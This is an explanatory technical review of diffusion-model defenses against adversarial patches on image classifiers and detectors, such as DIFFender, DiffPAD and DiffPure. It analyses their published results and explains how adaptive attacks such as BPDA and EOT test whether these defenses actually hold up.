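# Diffusion-based defenses against adversarial patches and how well they withstand adaptive attacks

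## What is an adversarial patch, and how can a diffusion model be used against one?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely to make a computer-vision model err. It can be a block of pixels in a digital file or a printed sticker on a real object, and researchers have built patches against image classifiers, person detectors, and systems that recognize faces or traffic signs. Some newer defenses use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in steps. Such a defense estimates which pixels belong to the patch, uses the diffusion model to repaint them from their surroundings, and passes the repaired image to an ordinary classifier. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented *DIFFender*, the first such method they knew of, and Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed with *DiffPAD*. Both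 groups report high accuracy under attack. Whether that accuracy would hold against a more determined attacker depends on how the denoising works and how the attacker targets it.

### The patch threat model

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a small printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view.

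In symbols, a patch turns a clean image x into

x_adv = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ δ

Here δ is the attacker's pattern, and A is a mask of the same size as the image, with the value 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the image stays exactly as it was, and inside the patch nothing of the original remains. The attacker may give δ any valid pixel values and can often choose the position of the patch as well; the limit is on the area. (Fu and colleagues use the same formula but describe A as the region outside the patch, which must be a slip, since the formula would then replace everything except the patch.)

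Most earlier work on attacks and defenses assumed that the attacker could change every pixel, but only slightly. This limit is expressed as an ℓp bound. The most common one, ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. A patch is easy to see, but Brown and colleagues argued that attackers don't need to hide it, because many systems run without a human checking each input, and people who do notice a patch may take it for art. They also warned that defenses designed for small changes might not work against large local ones.

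Four patch attacks recur in the tests of diffusion defenses:

- AdvP is the attack of Brown and colleagues. It trains a single patch over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so that the patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen.
- LaVAN, from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, covers about 2% of the pixels, away from the main object, and pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong class and away from whichever class currently ranks highest.
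- GDPA, from Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, trains a neural network to produce both the pattern and its location for each image.
- RHDE, from Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, leaves the pattern alone. It takes a real sticker and searches for a damaging position and angle with an evolutionary algorithm, using only the model's output scores.

The four attacks differ widely in strength. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Kang and colleagues tested all four on Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, with no defense in place, using ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy fell to 0.0% under AdvP and 8.2% under LaVAN, but only to 39.8% under RHDE and 64.8% under GDPA. A defense that scores 70% against GDPA is therefore only about 5 percentage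 points better than no defense.

### How a diffusion model works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which DiffPAD builds. It begins by destroying images. A fixed procedure mixes a clean image x with random noise in T = 1,000 small steps, and one formula gives the result after any number t of them:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t. The amount of noise added at step s is β_s, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. On this schedule, the image's weight falls to about 0.89 after 150 steps, 0.28 after 500, 0.08 after 700 and less than 0.02 after 900, while the noise's weight rises towards 1. Halfway through, at step 500, the noise has more than three times the weight of the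 image.

A neural network, ε_θ, learns to undo the damage. In training it receives a noisy image x_t and the step number t and has to predict the noise in it; the training procedure adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that prediction. To make an image, one starts from noise and repeats a small correction, with α_t = 1 − β_t:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z

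The bracket subtracts a little of the predicted noise. The last term adds a smaller amount of fresh noise z at every step except the last, and the designer fixes its size σ_t in advance. The process can also start from a half-noised photograph instead of pure noise. It then keeps whatever structure is still visible through the noise and fills in the rest with something plausible. Because the added noise is random, two runs on the same photograph produce slightly different pictures.

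There is also a shortcut. Since the network predicts all the noise in x_t, one can solve the noising formula for the clean image and get an estimate at once:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

A one-step estimate of the clean image takes one evaluation of the network, while stepwise denoising may take hundreds. The estimate is blurry because a network that minimises squared error outputs an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. A blurred estimate is good enough for some purposes, and DIFFender relies on this kind of estimate to find the patch.

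### DiffPure, and why patches get past it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced a defense called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure adds noise to the whole input up to a chosen noise level t*, between 0 and 1, denoises the result step by step, and passes it to the classifier. This general approach is called diffusion purification. It is convenient because it requires no retraining of the classifier and no examples of the attack.

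Nie and colleagues offered two theorems in support. The first states that the statistical distance between clean and attacked images (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) can only shrink as noise is added, so enough noise will hide any perturbation, though it will also hide the picture. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one, with an upper bound equal to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. The defender therefore wants the smallest t* that still removes the attack. A small t* is enough when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Nie and colleagues used 0.3 in their illustrations with faces, where the attack could change each value by up to 16/255.

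A patch changes this calculation. At a noise level of 0.15 on the schedule above, with pixel values running from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 of the full range shrinks to roughly 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46, about eight times as large. A pixel inside a patch may differ from the original by as much as 2, and that difference shrinks only to about 1.8, roughly four times the noise's standard deviation. Because the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, a patch's larger shapes and colour areas can also survive noise that would hide any one of its pixels.

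Kang and colleagues tried to remove the patch by raising the noise level t*. The patch survived denoising at 0.15 and 0.5, while 0.7 and 0.9 destroyed the image's overall structure, including the object to be classified. They concluded that no single noise level could remove a patch and keep the content. They suggest that this may be because a diffusion model learns what real photographs look like, and a patch, whether an intricate artificial pattern or an ordinary sticker in an odd place, doesn't match what it has learned. At about 0.5, however, the model restored the surroundings well but the patch area incorrectly, with errors that varied between runs. This reveals the patch's location, which led to the idea of repainting only that area.

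### Attacks that take the defense into account

A defense can stop a patch from working without removing it from the image. Fu and colleagues made AdvP and LaVAN patches against a modern classifier, ConvNeXt, and added defenses only afterwards. Without a defense, the classifier got 4.7% and 3.9% of the patched images right. With DiffPure, it got 74.3% and 74.5% right, close to the 76.4% it got on clean images with DiffPure. Plain JPEG compression did about as well. Such patches are easily disrupted. When Karmon and colleagues shifted a patch made for one particular image by a single pixel, the classifier returned to its original label with high confidence. Almost any disturbance of the pixels may be enough to stop a patch if the attacker did not expect it.

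Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defined the terms that the field still uses. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier, its weights and the defense, but not the random numbers the defense will draw when it processes the image. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense after its makers have completely specified it. Athalye and colleagues hold that anyone proposing a defense must attempt such an attack.

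The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a standard test. Let L be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker takes a small step α in that direction and repeats:

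x^{k+1} = Π( x^k + α · sign(∇L(x^k, y)) )

The projection Π pulls the image back inside the permitted set after each step. Under an ℓ∞ bound, that set is a box around the clean image. For a patch, the attacker updates only the pixels where A = 1 and keeps them within the range of valid colours.

Gradient-based attacks need a gradient that points in a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient failures that result from a defense's design, and they identified three causes. An operation such as rounding may have no usable derivative. Randomness makes the gradient from any one run unreliable. Very long computations can make the gradient vanish or explode as it propagates back to the input. A diffusion defense against patches can suffer from all three at once, because it thresholds a difference map to obtain a mask, draws random noise, and evaluates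 a large network repeatedly.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack a defense whose derivative is missing or useless. The attacker runs the real defense g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces it with a simple differentiable function that behaves similarly. Many defenses return an image close to the one they received, so this replacement can be the identity function. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image g(x) and applies it directly to x. This simplest form of BPDA amounts to the straight-through estimator, which people also use to pass gradients through rounding or thresholding steps. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomized defenses by averaging the gradients from several runs, so that each step improves the attack across the distribution of random outcomes rather than for a single run.

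Athalye and colleagues used these tools to examine nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference of 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. Two of the defenses resemble diffusion defenses. One resized and padded the input at random. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The other, PixelDefend, cleaned images with an earlier kind of generative model. Its developers had thought an attack through the whole procedure impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. They reported 46% robust accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

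Kang and colleagues tested DiffPure in the same way, using BPDA with 100 attack steps per image on 512 photographs. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, from their tests on Inception-V3 and from those of Fu and colleagues on ConvNeXt.

| Defense | AdvP, made without regard to the defense | LaVAN, made without regard to the defense | AdvP with BPDA | LaVAN with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
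| None | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| JPEG compression | 74.9 | 73.9 | 0.4 | 15.2 |
| DiffPure | 74.3 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

Small differences between the left and right halves are not meaningful, because the classifiers differ and Kang and colleagues counted only images that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly. The collapse is far too large for these differences in method to explain. Against LaVAN, DiffPure did no better than JPEG compression. Even without an attack, DiffPure lowered Inception-V3's accuracy on the same photographs from 100% to 65.2%.

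A low score like this is conclusive, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defense is broken. A high score is harder to interpret, because a misleading gradient can produce one. This happened with Sabre, a 2024 defense that also processes images before classification. One version of its code rounded every input value to a multiple of 1/7, so pixels of brightness 0.45 and 0.46 both became 3/7. Because the rounding hides such small changes, the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Sabre appeared to keep 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) switched the rounding off while computing the attack and back on for the final test, and robust accuracy was 0%.

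BPDA can itself make a defense look more robust than it is. Every step in the first release of Sabre's code had a proper derivative, but the evaluation still used BPDA, which replaced good gradients with poor ones. When Carlini removed the unnecessary approximation, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and it reached zero with 100 attack steps instead of 7. This matters for patch defenses because the published tests of both DIFFender and DiffPAD use BPDA. A defense can also fail even if its makers tried to adapt their attack to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses whose makers had all attempted adaptive evaluations, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them.

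## How does DIFFender find a patch and repaint it?

DIFFender relies on an effect that Kang and colleagues noticed when they ran DiffPure at a noise level of 0.5. The patch, unlike the background, came out wrong and different in each run. Subtracting one reconstruction from another therefore leaves a strong residue where the patch is and little elsewhere. Kang and colleagues named this effect Adversarial Anomaly Perception. DIFFender turns the residue into a mask and repaints the masked area with Stable Diffusion, a text-prompted image generator. Wei, Kang and colleagues later extended the method to infrared cameras and described some of its steps more fully in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024).

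### Why a patch might stand out

Kang and colleagues suggest that patches likely stand out because neither an intricate artificial pattern nor a misplaced sticker matches the natural images used to train the diffusion model. Their evidence for this is thin. It consists mainly of difference maps for ImageNet photographs, which show that the patch area is much brighter than the rest but not why. Heavy noise wipes out fine detail, so the model has to fill it in, and the results will vary most where a picture contains a lot of detail that can't be inferred from the surroundings. If this explains the brightness, a page of print or a crowded shop window would also stand out, even if nobody had designed it to fool a classifier. Pasting in harmless squares with as much detail as a patch, and comparing the maps, would help to separate the two explanations.

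The results for stickers do not fit the original explanation well. Under RHDE, the attack that uses real stickers, DIFFender raised the accuracy of Inception-V3 only from 39.8% to 53.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the stickers' irregular shapes and natural appearance. But if a misplaced sticker were as anomalous to a diffusion model as an optimised pattern, looking natural should not help the attacker much. Part of the shortfall may instead arise because a sticker can hide a part of the object that the classifier needs.

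A later defense, *Diffbias*, builds on the related observation that, during denoising, the biases in the model's predictions differ markedly between patches and clean images. This supports the idea that diffusion models handle patches unusually, but doesn't explain why. *Diffbias* also chooses adaptively which denoising steps to examine, whereas DIFFender always works at one noise level.

### From a noisy image to a mask

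DIFFender finds the patch using one-step estimates of the clean image, because running the full denoising chain several times would be slow. The estimates are blurry, but Kang and colleagues found that they still differ most inside the patch.

The defense first adds noise to the image up to t* = 0.5. It then makes two one-step estimates, x_a with a text prompt and x_b with empty text. The prompt can be a single word, and Kang and colleagues used "adversarial" in the version that they wrote by hand. To make the result more stable, DIFFender repeats the comparison m = 3 times and averages:

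M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) · Σ_i (x_a^i − x_b^i) )

M̂ is the estimated mask. Binarizing means setting every value above a threshold θ to 1 and every other value to 0. Three comparisons of two estimates each make six network calls. (The printed sum runs from 0 to m, which would make it eight, but the text gives three comparisons.)

Wei and colleagues also describe steps that the formula omits. DIFFender computes the differences in Stable Diffusion's latent, a compressed version of the image with several channels. It takes their absolute values, adds them up across channels, then averages and normalizes them. Without the absolute values, random differences with opposite signs would partly cancel in the average.

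The paper is less clear about whether the two estimates in a pair start from the same noisy image. The description of the pipeline suggests that they do, in which case only the text could make them differ. But Wei and colleagues also write of "each pair of noisy inputs", which implies that noise is drawn separately for each estimate. The second reading is probably right, because DIFFender still works when both texts are empty, and two estimates from the same noisy image with the same text would be identical and give no mask. If so, the mask reflects both how much the model's estimates vary with the noise and how much they respond to the prompt.

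The thresholded mask has small errors, so DIFFender blurs it with a Gaussian filter and then dilates it, pushing its edges outwards. The final mask often extends slightly past the patch. The extra margin means repainting a little of the background, but it leaves no rim of patch pixels that could affect the classifier, and it helps the repainted area blend in.

### Repainting under the mask

For restoration, DIFFender passes the attacked image and the mask to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, whose network has five additional input channels to take in the mask. The model starts from noise and fills the masked area with content that matches the surroundings, guided by a second prompt, which is "clean" in the hand-written version. For this stage, Wei and colleagues run all T denoising steps to ensure that no effect of the patch survives.

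Restoration therefore takes more computation than localization. Wei and colleagues note that DIFFender can be set to run restoration only after localization has detected a patch. Few images in ordinary use carry a patch, so most would need only the short localization stage. On this basis, they describe DIFFender as several times more efficient than DiffPure, which sends every image through the long chain. The time saved in practice depends on how often localization raises a false alarm, and the ablations below suggest that false alarms are fairly common.

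### Tuning the prompts

DIFFender can run with hand-written prompts and no training, but its masks are then sometimes inaccurate. Kang and colleagues improve the masks by prompt tuning. Stable Diffusion turns each word of a prompt into a vector of numbers, and the vectors don't have to correspond to real words. Prompt tuning replaces the words with free vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. DIFFender has 16 such vectors for localization and 16 for restoration. If each has 768 entries, as in the infrared version, tuning adjusts fewer than 25,000 numbers in total.

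The training set is just as small: eight attacked images, all from one attack, AdvP, with patches covering 5% of the picture. Three losses guide the tuning. The first is a cross-entropy that compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true mask M:

L_CE = −Σ_i M_i · log(M̂_i)

As printed, this loss penalises only the patch pixels that the mask misses. A mask over the entire image would score perfectly. The other two losses work against that, because both compare the repainted image x_r with the clean original x, and needless repainting moves the image away from the original. One of them is the plain pixel difference:

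L_1 = |x_r − x|

The other, d, passes both images through a neural network and sums the squared differences between their internal features over several layers, with a weight for each channel. It is meant to measure how different the images look to a classifier, which may not match how many pixels differ. DIFFender adds the three losses without weighting them.

To reduce L_1 and d by gradient descent, the defenders have to backpropagate, at least approximately, from the repainted image to the prompts. An attacker who wants gradients through the restoration step has to do much the same calculation, but has to continue it back to the input pixels.

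### Which parts of DIFFender do the work?

Kang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the defense one at a time. The table gives the results on Inception-V3 in percent, as Wei and colleagues report them. The test used 512 photographs, so each one accounts for about 0.2 percentage points. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks were adaptive and used BPDA, while GDPA and RHDE were not adapted to the defense.

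| Version | No attack | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| Full DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Masked area blanked, no repainting | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 48.0 |
| Empty prompts | 89.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Hand-written prompts | 87.3 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
| Tuned without L_CE | 91.8 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 49.2 |
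| Tuned without L_1 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 52.7 |
| Tuned without d | 90.2 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 |

Most of DIFFender's protection comes from finding the patch. Accuracy under AdvP was 0% without a defense and 84.0% when the researchers set the masked pixels to zero instead of repainting them. Repainting, which uses a long denoising chain, raised accuracy to 88.3%, a gain of 4.3 points, or 22 of the 512 images.

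Wei and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the repainting step. A patch may hide an important part of the object, which repainting can recover, and the longer chain adds randomness, which they say helps against adaptive attacks. The table supports only the first reason. Repainting adds between 4.3 and 5.5 points under the four attacks, but it also adds 5.1 points when there is no attack. On Swin-S, a transformer classifier, it adds 5.1 points on clean images and only 1.2 to 4.1 under attack. If this randomness made the defense more robust, the gain should be larger under the adaptive attacks than on clean images. It isn't, although an attack with BPDA's stand-in gradients may have been too weak to show a difference.

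Under AdvP, accuracy depends more on the prompts than on the repainting. Empty prompts lower it by 11.9 points, to 76.4%. Yet this version, with no training and no text to guide it, still raises accuracy from zero, which is the best evidence in the table that variation between noisy reconstructions locates patches. With the handwritten prompts "adversarial" and "clean", DIFFender gets only eight more images right under AdvP than with empty prompts, and its accuracy on clean photographs is slightly lower, so the words themselves are evidently of little use in finding patches.

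Nearly all the benefit of tuning against AdvP comes from better localization, which DIFFender learns from real masks. When tuned without L_CE, the loss that uses the patch's true position, it scores 76.2% under AdvP, one fewer correct image than with empty prompts. Tuning helps most against AdvP, the attack that supplied the eight training images. It adds 11.9 points there, compared with 5.1 for LaVAN, 3.9 for GDPA and 6.5 for RHDE. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to attacks absent from training, but less than half for LaVAN. The other two losses matter less. Leaving out either one results in six fewer correct images under AdvP, which is too small a difference to say much. Dropping L_1 also lowers accuracy on clean photographs by about 3 points, as one would expect if L_1 discourages needlessly large masks.

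In the column without an attack, accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3% after the pixels DIFFender masked were blanked. Unless resizing or some other side effect caused the drop, the mask covered something important in about one clean photograph in seven, and it presumably covered something harmless in others. The normalization step may cause these false detections. If it rescales each difference map to its own maximum, as is common, every image will have some area above the threshold, and the defense will need a separate rule for deciding that there is no patch.

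Wei and colleagues also varied the size of AdvP patches, keeping the prompts tuned for patches that cover 5% of the image. DIFFender kept 86.1% of the images correctly classified with patches covering 0.5% of the image, 87.3% at 1%, 88.3% at 5%, 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. Larger patches leave less of the object to recognize and less context for repainting, so accuracy could fall even if DIFFender located the patches correctly. The smallest patches fooled the undefended classifier on only about a third of the images, yet DIFFender did no better against them than against patches ten times as large. The errors it makes even on clean photographs seem to limit its accuracy.

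These results make the mask the obvious target for an attacker. A patch that localization misses reaches the classifier unchanged. If the defense skips restoration whenever it detects nothing, the attacker would only have to deal with six network calls, some random noise and a threshold, instead of the long restoration chain.

### Faces, printed patches and infrared images

The face-recognition tests used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs, and a recognition network called FaceNet. Kang and colleagues did not retune the prompts for faces. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 56.3% to 81.1% under the GDPA attack and from 42.8% to 60.7% under RHDE, and stayed at 100% without an attack. JPEG compression cut accuracy on clean faces to 44.1%, probably because recognizing a face depends on small local features that compression damages. DIFFender leaves those features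 alone if its localization finds nothing to mask. Tuning made little difference, since empty prompts gave 79.3% under GDPA and 57.2% under RHDE. Neither attack took DIFFender into account, so the results are evidence that the localization carries over to faces, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets it.

For the physical tests, the researchers chose objects from ten common ImageNet categories, generated patches digitally, and stuck printed copies on the real objects in the same positions. They then filmed the objects from several angles and distances and used 256 frames for each condition. When the objects faced the camera, Inception-V3 classified 28.9% of frames correctly without a defense and 80.9% with DIFFender. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.7% when the objects were turned by 30 degrees, and from 35.9% to 73.8% at varying distances. The defense therefore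 still works when the viewpoint changes and the patches are printed imperfectly. But frames of the same few objects resemble one another, so 256 frames provide much less evidence than 256 separate photographs. Wei and colleagues also describe no attempt to make the printed patches evade localization.

Infrared images required changes to the method. They made up only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data and have little texture or colour, so the model tended to repaint them with material from ordinary photographs. Wei and colleagues addressed this by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary. They paired ten infrared images with captions such as "a picture in the style of" followed by the token, froze the model, and trained only the token's vector to reduce the usual denoising error. DIFFender appends this token to both prompts and leaves it fixed during tuning.

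They also added two losses. The first penalises uneven temperature in the repaired image, because infrared attacks use insulating material that creates cold or warm spots. It also includes a measure of similarity to the clean image, but minimising that term as printed would make the two images less similar, so a minus sign is probably missing. The second loss compares the edges in the two images, since edges carry most of the information in an infrared picture.

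The test used 128 images of pedestrians and counted an attack as successful when a detector's confidence fell below 0.5. The infrared version of DIFFender reduced the success rate against the detector YOLOv3 from 84.4% to 14.8% for the AIP attack and from 89.1% to 10.2% for the UAP attack. The token helped mostly in restoration, where it kept the model from painting visible-light content into the image.

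Without these changes, DIFFender caused YOLOv3 to miss 42.2% of the pedestrians in images with no patch, more than the 24.2% it missed under UAP. Possibly DIFFender always masks some part of the image, so when there is no patch, the mask may land on a pedestrian, whom Stable Diffusion then paints over. The infrared version reduced the misses on clean images to 7.0%. In physical trials with people wearing UAP patches, it lowered the attack's success rate from 76.6% to 19.5% when they faced the camera, and from 53.9% to 28.9% when they stood at an angle of 30 degrees.

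## How do DiffPAD and DISPATCH compare an image with its regenerated copy?

DiffPAD and DISPATCH each make one reconstruction and compare it with the input image, whereas DIFFender finds a patch by comparing several reconstructions with one another. Both use an existing diffusion model and need no text prompts. DiffPAD places a single square over the area that changed most and repaints that square from its surroundings. DISPATCH, a defense for object detectors, replaces the input pixels with regenerated ones wherever the two differ enough.

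### How DiffPAD restores a shrunken image

Fu and colleagues observed that compressing an image can weaken a patch, which suggested to them that patches are highly sensitive to changes in resolution. DiffPAD therefore shrinks the image fourfold in each direction, so a 256×256 image becomes 64×64. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs then enlarges the small image to its original size, filling in the missing detail with content that should look more like a photograph than like a patch.

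The enlarged image must still agree with the small one, and DiffPAD enforces this at every denoising step. The network produces its one-step estimate of the clean image, x̂_0. DiffPAD corrects the estimate, adds noise again and goes on to the next step. The procedure closely resembles DiffPIR, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration*. The corrected estimate x̃_0 is the image x that minimises

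‖y − H(x)‖² + η_t · ‖x − x̂_0‖²

Here y is the small image and H is the shrinking operation. The first term keeps x consistent with y, and the second, weighted by η_t = ᾱ_t σ²/(1 − ᾱ_t), keeps x close to the network's estimate. DiffPAD sets σ, the assumed noise in y, to 0.001, so the first term counts for far more than the second. Fourier transforms give the exact solution without further network calls.

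DiffPAD makes 20 network calls for this restoration. Zhu and colleagues use 100 by default, but found that 20 worked nearly as well. When they filled square holes covering a quarter of a face photograph, the visual difference score between the results and the originals was 0.117 with 20 calls and 0.107 with 100.

DiffPAD uses the same model and the same minimisation to repaint the patch at the end. In that stage H blanks out the masked pixels, and the solution is

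x̃_0 = (M ⊙ y + η_t · x̂_0) / (M + η_t)

The mask M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to repaint, and the formula divides pixel by pixel. Where M = 0, it reduces to the network's estimate x̂_0. Where M = 1, it returns almost exactly the original pixel, whose weight stays at about 99% or more throughout the noise schedule described earlier. The original pixels where M = 0 don't influence the repainting, but any patch pixels where M = 1 stay in the image.

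### From restoration error to a square mask

After the first restoration, DiffPAD subtracts the restored image from the one it received. It then has to work out which of the differences come from a patch. It estimates the size of the patch first, using a threshold τ that depends on the mean squared error (MSE) of the whole image:

τ = μ · MSE + ν, with μ = 0.066 and ν = 14.90

(The printed formula divides the plain distance between the two images by the number of values, without squaring it. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, that quantity could never exceed 0.6 for an image of this size, while another of DiffPAD's settings assumes errors of around 60. The squared version must be the intended one.)

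DiffPAD estimates the area of the patch by counting the pixels whose difference exceeds τ. If the MSE is 300, for example, τ is 34.7. If about 3,280 pixels exceed it, or 5% of the image, DiffPAD assumes a square patch with sides of 57 pixels. It then slides a window of that size across the difference map and chooses the position that contains the most pixels above a fixed threshold of 9. It masks the window and repaints it with another 20 network calls.

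Fu and colleagues describe DiffPAD as more efficient than DIFFender. DIFFender needs only six network calls for localization, compared with DiffPAD's 20, but DiffPAD saves far more computation in the repainting. On average, DiffPAD took 2.45 seconds per 256×256 image, compared with 8.59 seconds for DiffPure.

DiffPAD treats an image as clean and leaves it unchanged if its restoration error (MSE) is below 62, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. This rule probably spares fewer clean photographs than one might expect. When Zhu and colleagues restored ImageNet photographs after shrinking them fourfold and adding slight noise, the average result corresponded to an MSE of roughly 310. On faces, leaving out the noise cut the error by about half. A similar improvement on ImageNet would still leave a typical clean photograph at around 160, far above the limit.

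Fu and colleagues show clean photographs in which DiffPAD found a patch that wasn't there. The false patches were small, and the repainting restored nearly the same content, so the mistakes did little harm. Without an attack, accuracy on 512 photographs that Inception-V3 had classified correctly was 94.1% with DiffPAD and 91.4% with DIFFender.

The assumption of a single square is more restrictive. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for irregular shapes such as adversarial eyeglasses. An attacker could also spread the same area over a strip 16 pixels wide and 205 long. Even if DiffPAD estimated the area perfectly, its 57-pixel square window would cover little more than a quarter of the strip. If the attacker used two small patches far apart, the window could cover only one.

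### The theorem behind the size estimate

Fu and colleagues support the threshold rule with a theorem, which they adapted from the one that Nie and colleagues proved for DiffPure. Let x_adv be the attacked image, x̂_adv its reconstruction, |A| the number of pixels in the patch and d the number of values in the image. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

‖x̂_adv − x_adv‖ ≤ 2ε|A| + γ·C_ε + √(e^γ − 1) · C_ξ

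C_ξ = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/ξ)) + 4·log(1/ξ))

In this formula, ε limits how far the patch can change a pixel, C_ε limits the size of the network's output relative to the noise, and γ is the sum of the noise amounts β_t over the whole process. The right-hand side grows linearly with the patch's area, which led Fu and colleagues to look for a linear rule linking the threshold to the restoration error.

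The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. On the standard schedule, γ is about 10, and √(e^γ − 1) is about 152. A 256×256 colour image has d = 196,608 values, so C_ξ is at least √(2d), or about 627. The last term alone is therefore at least about 95,000. Two images with pixel values between −1 and 1 can be at most 2√d apart, or about 887, so the bound is over a hundred times larger than any possible distance.

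This problem doesn't depend on the exact schedule. The last term exceeds the greatest possible distance whenever e^γ is more than 3, or γ is more than about 1.1. The standard schedule passes that point at around step 330 of 1,000, and any process that ends in nearly pure noise goes far beyond it. Estimating a patch's size from the error would require rearranging the inequality into a lower bound on |A|, which would always be negative. DiffPure's version of the theorem is less affected because DiffPure stops at a low noise level, and at t* = 0.15 the corresponding term is about 330.

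The theorem also describes a different procedure from DiffPAD's. Its proof covers noising and ordinary denoising, with no small image to guide the result. The theorem concerns the total error, whereas DiffPAD needs a threshold for individual pixels.

We can also expect the error to grow with the area for a simpler reason. If a patch covers a fraction f of the image, and the mean squared errors inside and outside it are e_p and e_b, the overall MSE is f·e_p + (1 − f)·e_b. For fixed e_p and e_b, this is a straight line in f. But e_b differs between photographs, because grass or print is harder to restore than sky. That may be why Fu and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they estimated the patch size directly from the total error. Raising the threshold with the MSE probably helps because it excludes more of the background error in detailed photographs.

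The main support for the rule is therefore experimental. Fu and colleagues made AdvP and LaVAN patches against two classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin-V2, with 25 examples for each attack. The patches covered 3%, 5% or 7% of the image at random positions. For each example, they searched for the threshold that best estimated the patch's true area. The best threshold rose linearly with the MSE, and they chose μ and ν by a grid search.

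They then compared the chosen squares with the real patches by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It averaged between 80.4% and 86.7% across the two attacks, two classifiers and three patch sizes. This is evidence only that the threshold rule works, though Fu and colleagues treat it as strong evidence for the theorem. They had also used the same attacks, classifiers and sizes to establish the rule, so the test doesn't show how well it carries over to other patches.

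An overlap of 83% between the window and the patch can be harmless or serious, depending on the window's size and position. If the window is centred but too large, it covers the whole patch and some background, whereas one that is too small leaves 17% of the patch's area exposed. For a patch 57 pixels wide, a window of the right size that is 5 pixels out of place leaves about 9% exposed. DIFFender widens its mask to allow for such errors, but DiffPAD has no comparable step.

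### How DiffPAD performs when the attacker ignores it

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt with DiffPAD classified 82.3% correctly both without an attack and under AdvP, 82.2% under LaVAN and 80.4% under GDPA. Without a defense, ConvNeXt got 83.9% right on clean images and almost none under AdvP or LaVAN. GDPA was too weak to be a serious test, since the undefended classifier still scored 77.1% against it. Swin-V2 scored similarly with DiffPAD, at 82.1% under AdvP and 81.4% under LaVAN.

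DiffPAD's lead over older methods is small. Fu and colleagues compared it with SAC, which finds patches with a trained segmentation network, and Jedi, which looks for areas of unusually high entropy. Under AdvP and LaVAN, DiffPAD beat the better of the two by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points on ConvNeXt and by 0.6 to 1.0 on Swin-V2. SAC and Jedi took about 0.3 seconds per image, roughly an eighth of DiffPAD's time. These attacks are an easy test, because JPEG compression also stops most of the patches.

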